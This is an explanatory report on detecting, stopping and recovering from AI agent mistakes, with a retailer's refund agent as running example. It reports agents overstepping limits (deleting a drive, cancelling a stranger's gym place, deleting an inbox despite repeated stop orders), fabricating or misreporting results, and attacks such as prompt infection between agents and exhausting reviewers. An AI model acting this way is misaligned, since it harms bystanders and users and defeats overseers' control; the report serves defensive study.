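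The advantage came late in the runs, when agents that could rewind kept completing more assignments after those that carried on from their mistakes had stopped improving. This is good evidence that undoing a mistake can be better than building on it. But the tests measured completed work, not harm. The agent also had to recognise that it was stuck, so one that confidently refunds the wrong customers would have no reason to rewind.

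AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a payment or an email. It doesn't repeat the calls made before the checkpoint, because it restores their results from a log. But if the agent rewinds to a point before a payment, it could still pay again. The note might mention the payment, but the model may ignore the note, so the payment service still has to detect the duplicate payment.

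Few researchers have worked on recovery of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the work is about storing and finding information rather than correcting it. Agents that keep information also need more repair after a mistake. Suppose the refund agent kept notes between sessions and wrote down that customers who ask about an order want their money back. Cancelling the mistaken refunds would leave the note in place, and the agent could make the same mistake the next day. The retailer would also have to delete the note, any summaries based on it, and any copies that other agents had made.

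### When an action removes the way back

Some mistakes remove the means of undoing them. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to clear the cache (temporary files) of one project. The agent instead ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, where files a person deletes usually go, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

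The recycle bin could restore only files that were deleted through it, and checkpoints of the project's workspace wouldn't have covered the rest of the drive. The user needed a limit that kept the agent inside the project's folder, or a backup on another device. A company could also replace the delete command with a tool that moves files to a folder the agent can't empty, as long as the agent has no other way to delete files.

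In another case, an agent harmed someone who had no connection to it. An Australian man named Andrew was using an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to an ABC News report quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

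Andrew asked the agent to reverse the change. It replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", and gave the system's authorisation rules as the reason, according to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cited the case as an example of an agent carrying out a request in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved. Andrew's account should be treated with some caution because he works for a company that sells AI products.

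If the account is right, the agent could remove a stranger's reservation but not restore it. Trying the reverse action first, on Andrew's own place, would have shown this without harming anyone else. The gym's staff could presumably have put the person back by hand, but only if someone told them in time. Once the place in the class had gone to the next person in line, staff could have returned it only by taking it from that person, who had also done nothing wrong.

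## Noticing an error and stopping the agent in time

Most repairs have a deadline, as with the stranger's place on the gym's waiting list. The retailer can cancel a refund while it is in the 20-minute queue and restore a record while a backup still holds it. Whether it can act in time depends on the detection window, the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone or something can stop it.

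Suppose an agent makes ten changes a minute, and a fault makes all of them wrong. If an employee notices after 20 minutes, the agent has already made 200 wrong changes. If stopping the agent takes another five minutes, the total is 250.

Wrong changes = changes per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

The retailer could instead use software that blocks the agent after every 50 changes until someone finishes a check. If the check always detects the fault, the agent can make at most 50 wrong changes, even if the employee is at lunch. If the check detected the fault only half the time, the agent would make 100 wrong changes on average.

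A shorter window would also have reduced the loss from the hour of mistaken refunds. If someone had stopped the agent and the queue at 9:20 instead of 10:00, all 50 refunds requested by then would still have been in the queue, and the retailer would have lost nothing. Each minute of delay after 9:20 released another $200.

For some actions, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, no realistic window is short enough, and only a check beforehand can help.

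### What went wrong in 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University (2026) studied how long errors go unnoticed. They took 95 failed runs from two public collections. In each run, several AI agents had worked together, mostly on research questions or programming. Anthropic's model Claude read every run in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against that error, and what the agents did about it.

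Errors tended to come early in the 88 runs from the larger collection. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had enough information to make a better one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

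The agents often had the information they needed to catch the error. In 68 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had this evidence and didn't act on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

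An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents responded to some kind of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have made it again.

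Claude also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on it. More than one control could qualify in each run.

| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the agents didn't use | 74% |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and permitted actions at the start | 67% |
| Check against the environment | Compares the agent's beliefs with the actual files, pages or records | 43% |
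| Stall rule | Ends a run that has stopped making progress | 40% |
| Source rule | Refuses to store a fact without a source | 38% |
| Human review | Has a person examine the work | 33% |
| Tests | Run the result against known requirements | 21% |

These percentages are judgements about recorded runs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so an independent judge might have read the evidence and ignored it, as the agents did. The researchers also didn't have people repeat Claude's work. People had earlier labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's results were within one step of those labels in 59% of them. Some disagreement was inevitable because the labellers were answering a slightly different question.

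Including only failed runs also makes the agents look worse at correcting themselves. An agent that noticed and fixed its error would probably have completed the task, so its run would have been left out. The study therefore can't show how often agents recover.

The agents were older systems, from collections published in 2025, and in 92 runs they never acted on a system that anyone else used, so the results provide little evidence about payments or emails. But newer agents have a similar timing problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, manually annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents built on seven frontier models. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes failures on long tasks to a single early mistake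 that agents rarely catch or reverse, rather than to a higher rate of mistakes.

Checking only the final result is therefore a poor way for the retailer to catch errors. If the agent misreads which of two lamps broke, the refund, the note in the customer's record and the confirmation email will be consistent with one another but wrong. A check right after the agent chooses the order could catch the mistake before any of these steps.

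### Automatic checks and independent review

Ordinary software can make the fastest checks. In the hour of mistaken refunds, a rule that rejected order numbers in the phone number field would have stopped the first bad edit, and an alarm could have alerted an employee within a minute. But the rule wouldn't have caught the bad refunds, because each was for a plausible amount on a real order. Catching them would have required software that could detect that the customers had only asked a question.

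A second model can make that kind of judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the company's coding agent. A fast filter screens each potentially harmful action before the agent takes it, and a slower stage reconsiders any action the filter blocks. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted.

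In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model checking refunds could make the same mistake if a customer wrote, "I hope you can sort this out."

The check doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, so instructions that an attacker has planted there can't reach it. But without this information, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented the number of the job it is trying to delete.

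Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If the retailer's agent made four calls in each of 10,000 daily sessions, a check that wrongly blocked 0.4% of them would block 160 legitimate calls a day. A less strict check would block fewer legitimate calls but miss more errors.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes.

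The retailer would probably gain more by giving one reviewer different evidence. A reviewer that reads only the agent's summary, which says that a lamp arrived broken, can't discover that the customer was asking about a delivery date. It should read the customer's message and the delivery record instead. If a customer lies about a broken lamp, even those may not reveal the lie, and the retailer might need to ask for a photograph.

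Checks also need to cover the software around the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge in 26 of one system's 58 runs in the larger collection. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The retailer's software should treat a crash as a failure and pass the case to an employee.

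### Stop rules and the OpenClaw inbox

A stop rule halts the agent under a fixed condition, so nobody has to decide whether its work is wrong. Anthropic's coding agent stops and turns to a person if an automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available, the software ends the run.

A rule against stalling could have helped in a case Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Ending the run after ten turns without progress would have avoided most of those turns. But the account would still have had the wrong name, because the agent changed it before it started waiting.

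Stop rules like these detect repetition and refusals, but not an agent that quickly and confidently refunds the wrong customers. The retailer therefore also needs a way for a person to stop the agent at any moment.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't stop her AI agent. She had connected OpenClaw, the agent from the gym case, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

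Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when the emails filled that space, the software compressed the earlier conversation, a step known as compaction. The agent then began deleting emails. Yue said that compaction had dropped her instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) published Yue's account with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands to delete more. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes by hand.

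According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters said that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". Yue's messages used other wording. If the commenters are right, ordinary software would have obeyed the exact command, but her messages went to the model as more text to interpret. A stop button would avoid this problem, since people in a hurry can't be expected to remember exact wording.

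Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue noticed the problem almost immediately, and most of the detection window was the time it took to stop the agent. Her instruction to wait, like the freeze at Replit, was only text. Giving the agent permission to read but not delete emails would have protected her inbox.

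The retailer's stop button should revoke the agent's credentials and pause the queue, without relying on the model to stop. The payment service will then reject the agent's token and the queue will release no more refunds, whatever the model produces. OpenAI's central halt system follows the same principle. A sudden stop can leave work half done, such as a refund with no note in the customer's record, so an employee should use the log to find unfinished cases.

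### How often people approve, interrupt and miss

If a person spots an error when the agent asks for permission, they can stop the agent before the error does any damage. But users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve them too. A better test includes a request that a careful reviewer would refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

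The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, which Microsoft's red team also exploited. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even near the start.

The people working in the test environment may have cared less because they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and used that result to justify making its automatic check the default. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

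If an employee were no better at spotting a faulty batch of changes than these testers were at spotting a dangerous command, about 370 wrong changes would get through on average despite the forced check every 50 changes, more than the 250 in the example without a forced check.

Approval requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, a command to run a script named "setup.py" doesn't show what the script does.

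People do better, though far from perfectly, when the request describes the effect in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

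Some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% of these participants let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 35% let it delete the timesheet.

Yan also tested whether people could reduce the number of requests by setting rules in advance. Another group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of their rules, so most decisions came back to them later. When asked about unrequested actions, they approved 66.8% of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, fewer than the people who decided on every action. Yet participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so the retailer shouldn't take its employees' confidence as evidence that approval works.

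Many people stop approving individual actions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work following one user message.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

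*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 coding sessions. In the sessions with Anthropic's agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then objected to what it had done. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. The sessions came from open-source developers who chose to share their records, so other users may behave differently.

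Objecting after the agent has acted works well for code, because a programmer can discard it before anyone uses it, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent. In the longest turns, which lasted 55 minutes or more, an agent making ten changes a minute could make 550 changes before the user saw the result.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeatedly approving an agent's requests may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking could therefore permanently allow actions that an employee approved only because they were tired or rushed.

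### Fewer approval points in better places

Asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only the riskiest ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests and then gets worse with each one. When that number is 50, reliability falls to 50% by the 75th request. When software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent only the 72% of actions it rated riskiest.

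The result follows from Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire, which he didn't fit to data on real people. The experiment with paid testers supports the general direction of the result but not the exact numbers. The simulation also shows how an attacker could tire a reviewer by having an agent make dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists several alternatives to asking people to approve every action. People can review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent partway through. The agent can also flag irreversible actions and flag when it is uncertain. Some evidence supports reviewing plans. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though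 plans may simply give them more to disagree with.

The retailer could use the three criteria in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, to decide which actions to monitor most closely. The paper recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to reverse, and when the agent has broad affordances. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as combining tools as it chooses or remembering things between sessions. Monitoring should happen before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything.

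The refund agent can now take only a fairly narrow range of actions, because it has a fixed set of tools and its credentials cover one customer at a time. These actions differ in how much is at stake and how easily they can be undone.

| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt name | Low | Restorable from the version history | Software checks the format, and an employee samples the changes |
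| Refund up to $100 | Low for one refund, high for hundreds | Easy to cancel in the queue, uncertain afterwards | Software watches the totals, and an employee samples the queue |
| Refund above $100 | Moderate | Easy to cancel in the queue, uncertain afterwards | An employee approves each one |
| Send a confirmation from a fixed template | Low | Irreversible once it leaves the queue | Software checks the recipient |
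| Send an email the agent wrote | Possibly very high | Irreversible once it leaves the queue | An employee reads it first, if the retailer allows such emails at all |

Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deletions and messages as irreversible, a stricter standard than the table uses. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so the retailer has a reason to reserve its employees' time for the actions that most need their attention.

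If 200 refunds a day exceed $100, four employees could each review 50 instead of one reviewing all 200. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each request whether the user could recover from the action. The retailer's request could show that the refund will leave the queue in 20 minutes, after which getting the money back depends on the customer. It should also show the customer's original message, since the agent's summary could repeat its mistake.

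Sampling works well for the smaller refunds. Suppose that in the hour of mistaken refunds the agent had also issued 150 genuine ones, so that half of its refunds were wrong. Every ten minutes, an employee reads three of the 50 new refunds alongside the customers' messages. The chance that all three are genuine is about 12% at one check and about 1% at two checks in a row, so the employee would almost certainly see a mistaken refund before the first one left the queue. If only one of the 50 refunds were wrong, the employee would have a 6% chance of picking it, but the retailer would lose at most $100 by missing it.

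## Estimating the risk that remains

Limits, backups and checks all leave some risk, and the retailer has to estimate how much before it can decide whether to accept it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the chance that a borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank won't recover, times the amount owed. The version for agents has similar parts:

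Expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity after recovery × reach

If each consequential call in a session has a chance h of being harmful, the chance that all T calls are harmless is (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one harmful action in the session is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^T.

When h × T is small, this probability grows almost in proportion to the number of calls. With h = 0.004, it is 4.7% for 12 calls and 9.2% for 24. Later it grows more slowly, because it can't exceed 100%. Doubling the calls from 250 to 500 raises it only from 63% to 87%. The formula also assumes that h is the same at every step. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, errors tended to come early, so halving the length of a session might not halve the risk.

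Severity after recovery is the amount at stake times (1 − recoverability). Recoverability is the chance that someone notices the harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then put it right. If the retailer notices 90% of bad refunds in time and gets the money back for 94% of those, recoverability is about 0.85. If it noticed every bad refund in time but could reverse only half of them, recoverability would be 0.5.

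Reach is a multiplier in the formula. A value of 1 means the harm stays within what the action normally affects, and 2.5 means it extends to two and a half times as much.

### A refund agent with $10,000 at stake

The refund agent can now pay each customer at most $200 a day. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent for trade customers, such as hotels that return lamps by the hundred. A harmful refund from this agent puts $10,000 at stake, and each session again has 12 consequential calls. Someone attacks the agent in 3% of sessions. The other values in the table are illustrative ones that Nagaraj and Lee chose for a simulation.

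| | Normal session | Session under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each call is harmful (h) | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| Probability of a harmful action in 12 calls | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| Recoverability | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Severity after recovery | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Reach | 1 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm | About $70 | About $17,000 |

The average over all sessions is 97% of $70 plus 3% of $17,000, or about $579. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the 3% of sessions under attack.

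An analyst who averaged each factor separately would get a much lower figure. The average probability is 7.3%, the average severity is $1,680 and the average reach is 1.045, which multiply to about $128. This is less than a quarter of the true average, because a high probability, a low chance of recovery and a wide reach always occur in the same sessions in the example, and averaging them separately leaves that out.

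The formula can also help the retailer compare improvements. A model that makes half as many errors would halve h in every session, reducing the average from $579 to $416. Permissions that an attacker can't extend would keep reach at 1 during an attack, reducing the average to $273. A recovery system that still works under attack would keep recoverability at 0.85, reducing the average to $170. The ranking could change with other values, and it doesn't account for what each improvement would cost.

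The formula counts only whether a harmful action occurs, so it understates the harm when a session has several. Under attack, the expected number of harmful calls in a session is 12 × 0.18, or 2.16. If each one cost the retailer the full amount, an attacked session would cost about $40,500 on average, and the average over all sessions would rise to about $1,285. Nagaraj and Lee derive a correction for harmful actions that occur at random at a steady rate. If N is the expected number per session, the simple formula understates the harm by a factor of N/(1 − e^(−N)). The factor is close to 1 when harmful actions are rare and 1.58 when N is 1. The retailer could avoid most of this problem by capping the total refunds in a session.

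### Why the factors worsen together

An attack can change every part of the formula at once. It makes the agent more likely to take harmful actions. It lowers recoverability if the attacker suppresses logs or moves the money before anyone can reverse the payment. It widens reach if the attacker gains extra privileges or uses permissions that the agent had but never needed. Banks use the term wrong-way risk for a similar problem, in which a customer may owe the most just when they are least able to pay.

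Accidents can have the same effect. Nagaraj and Lee describe a group of agents that help hospitals decide which patients need care most urgently. If a new pattern of illness appears, the agents' advice becomes less reliable, more of it concerns seriously ill patients, and the clinicians who normally overrule mistakes are overwhelmed. The retailer might have a similar problem during a product recall, when refund requests would be unusual and numerous, and employees would have less time to check each one.

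Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent using the values in the table, along with a rare class of large, irreversible transfers. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. The understatement is smaller than in the refund example, probably because recoverability for the irreversible transfers was zero with or without an attack.

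In the simulation, one session in 1,000 lost at least $373,084, about 210 times the average, and 98% of the worst 1% of sessions were under attack. These numbers are not a forecast, since at 10,000 sessions a day they would mean ten losses of that size every day, which few retailers could survive. The simulation shows that a deployer can face losses it can't absorb even if its average loss is tolerable or its agent is very accurate on ordinary days.

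### Finding numbers for the formula

Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating these values for real systems remains an unsolved problem. Harmful actions are rare, and attackers adapt, so last year's rate may be a poor predictor of next year's. A long run of tests without a failure sets only an upper limit on h, and only under the conditions tested.

The retailer can estimate reach most reliably, because it can calculate it from permissions and caps. It can estimate recoverability by planting mistakes, timing how long employees take to notice them, and trying the repairs. It should repeat the test with the logs missing or the payment service overloaded, since recovering under normal conditions is weak evidence that it could recover during an attack. It can estimate h in normal use by auditing a sample of sessions.

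The share of sessions under attack is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the share is 1% instead of 3%, the average harm falls from $579 to $240. If it is 10%, the average rises to about $1,765. The retailer should therefore calculate the harm for several plausible shares and choose limits that keep the harm acceptable even at the highest one. Nagaraj and Lee likewise recommend assuming pessimistic values and testing how much the answer changes.

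Financial loss is only one kind of harm. A session might lose $80, expose a customer's address and break a consumer law. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert one of these harms into another, so they estimate and limit each one separately. If the retailer priced a leaked address at $500, a large enough saving on refunds would appear to justify leaking addresses.

### One fault in every agent

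The average also doesn't show whether losses are spread evenly or concentrated on a few days. Suppose the trade agent handles 100 sessions a day. If attackers target three of them every day, the retailer loses about $58,000 a day. If they instead target all 100 sessions on 3% of days, the average is the same, but the retailer loses about $7,000 on most days and $1.7 million on roughly one day a month.

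Failures of the agents themselves can be just as concentrated. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents will fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If every failure comes from a fault that the agents share, all 100 will fail together on one day in a hundred. The company averages one agent failure a day in both cases. Even if only a tenth of each agent's failures came from a shared fault, all 100 would fail together about once every three years.

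A fault of this kind is a common cause. The shared part might be the underlying model, a prompt template, a tool, a password or a software package. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can start many copies of an agent from one specification, so one flaw appears in all of them. Human employees don't all start making the same mistake at the same time. The refund agent's 1,000 sessions in a busy hour are copies, so the retailer shouldn't treat them as 1,000 separate workers.

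Adding more agents doesn't reduce the average loss per agent from a fault they all share. Nagaraj and Lee prove this for a simple model in which a shared fault causes every agent to lose an amount M on a fraction p of days, and each agent also has independent losses that average μ a day. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent over the worst fraction w of days approaches M × p/w + μ, if p is no larger than w.

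If a shared fault costs each agent $1,000 on 3% of days and independent losses average $150 per agent a day, the average total loss is $180 per agent a day. Over the worst 5% of days, the average is $750, because three-fifths of those days include the shared fault. That figure would be the same for a company with 1,000 agents or 10,000. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards $150 as the company added agents, because low losses from some agents would offset high losses from others.

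Their simulation of customer-service agents gives a similar result. Covering recoverable losses at the 99% level required $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent for 256 agents using the same model. These amounts are also illustrative.

The retailer can reduce its exposure by updating copies in stages. If it had first sent the faulty model update to 5% of sessions, the hour of mistaken refunds would have included about eight bad requests instead of 150. The hourly cap of $20,000 also helps because it applies to all sessions combined. A list of the models, tools and passwords each agent depends on would show the retailer where one fault could affect several agents at once.

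### Errors and attacks that spread

Agents can also fail together because one passes its problem to another, even if they had no flaw in common at the start. In an attack called prompt infection, an attacker sends an agent text with instructions to copy that text into its messages, and each agent that obeys passes it on.

Whether such an attack dies out depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If an agent can reach eight others and has a 10% chance of compromising each, the ratio is 0.8. An attack on one agent would then affect about five agents on average before stopping. If the chance rises to 25%, the ratio is 2, and the attack can take over most of the group. In the model that Nagaraj and Lee use, a large outbreak reaches a fraction S of the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS) and β is the branching ratio. When β is 2, S is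 about 80%.

Segmentation divides agents into groups that can't affect one another, for example by giving each group its own passwords, files and message channels. In the simulation with a branching ratio of 2, dividing the agents into two groups limited an outbreak to 40% of the agents, and 16 groups limited it to 5%. These figures assume that the attack starts in only one group. An attacker who could start in all 16 would again reach 80% of the agents. Segmentation also wouldn't contain a faulty update sent to every group.

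Segmenting passwords and networks doesn't help much if agents can still persuade one another. A compromised agent might tell the refund agent that a manager has approved a payment, and the refund agent could then make the payment with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second route by which compromise spreads. If the branching ratio is 0.8 for the technical route and 0.4 for persuasion, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents, although neither route could sustain an outbreak alone.

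This sum assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the attack by both routes. If it could only persuade others, the outbreak would grow only when one of the two ratios exceeded 1 by itself. In either case, the retailer can reduce persuasion by limiting which agents can message one another and by checking the authority for each payment separately, never accepting a claim that a manager has approved something as approval.

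Ordinary mistakes also spread between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested it held the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

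A label on the file showing who created it, and from what source, would have made the mistake easier to catch. It also helps if agents pass information to each other in a strict form, like the one the retailer can use for customers' messages. Software can reject a form with no order number, but an agent reading a paragraph that leaves the number out may guess it.

Labels and logs also help the retailer find out why agents failed. If 40 agents fail on the same morning, they may all have received the same bad update, or one agent may have misled the others. Nagaraj and Lee warn that totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The two problems need different repairs, because undoing an update won't remove a false instruction from a shared file, and dividing the agents into groups won't fix an update that all of them received.

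### How much different models help

Using models from several companies gives partial protection against a common cause of failure. If one company releases a faulty update, the other companies' models keep working. An attack written for one model may not work on another, which lowers the branching ratio. But models from different companies also share the kind of mistakes that weaken a panel of AI reviewers.

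*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, found that models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when both the company and the design differed. According to Reid and colleagues, the study covered over 350 models, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

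*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, if two forecasters independently gave every coin toss in a series a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

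Extra copies of one model add little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

Suppose a retailer uses one model to review refunds issued by another. The refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to what misled the agent, 1 in 1,000 refunds will be wrong and still get through. If the reviewer instead accepts 60% of the agent's mistakes because the same things mislead it, 6 in 1,000 will. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that deployers should measure whether models fail together instead of assuming that models with different names fail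 differently. The retailer could do this by giving both models a set of past mistakes and counting how many both miss.

Ordinary software is a more reliable source of difference. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for an investment system run by AI agents, recommends combining several companies' models with calculation programs that don't use a language model. The paper proposes this combination but doesn't test how well it works. The reasoning still applies to the retailer's $100 ceiling, which can't make the agent's mistakes because it doesn't interpret the customer's message.

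Agents that use different models may still act alike if they copy one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, the agents share no model, prompt or tool, but each partly follows what the others are doing, and does so more closely under stress. Bad days then produce large losses across all the agents. Splitting the agents into groups that respond to different signals helps, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of groups.

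Nobody has tested whether AI agents copy one another more under stress. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that the paper cites, agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human finance professionals. This is reassuring for normal conditions. But agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so the tendency depends partly on the instructions a company writes.

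### Agents from other organisations

The retailer can list the models and passwords its own agents share, but it can't do the same for a supplier's agents. Reid and colleagues therefore divide deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties and no central authority sets the rules.

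A retailer's deployment can change category without the retailer noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, the retailer's agent is dealing with an agent that the retailer neither chose nor tested. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that reads such a site for market research could bring one of those instructions back to its company.

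Common causes are also harder to see across organisations. The retailer, its courier and its supplier might all depend on the same company's model without knowing that they share it. If that model failed, the courier might send parcels to the wrong depots on the same day that the retailer's agent misread complaints about those parcels. The retailer's plan to rely on its courier during a failure would be useless. Contracts can require partners to disclose which models they use and to take part in joint tests, but the retailer can't inspect a partner's agents unless the partner cooperates.

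An action is usually harder to undo once it involves another organisation. The retailer can restore an order in its own database in seconds. But if its agent has accepted a supplier's offer, cancelling may require the supplier's consent or a legal dispute, while both companies' agents continue to act on the order. An estimate based on the retailer's internal repairs would therefore understate this agent's risk.

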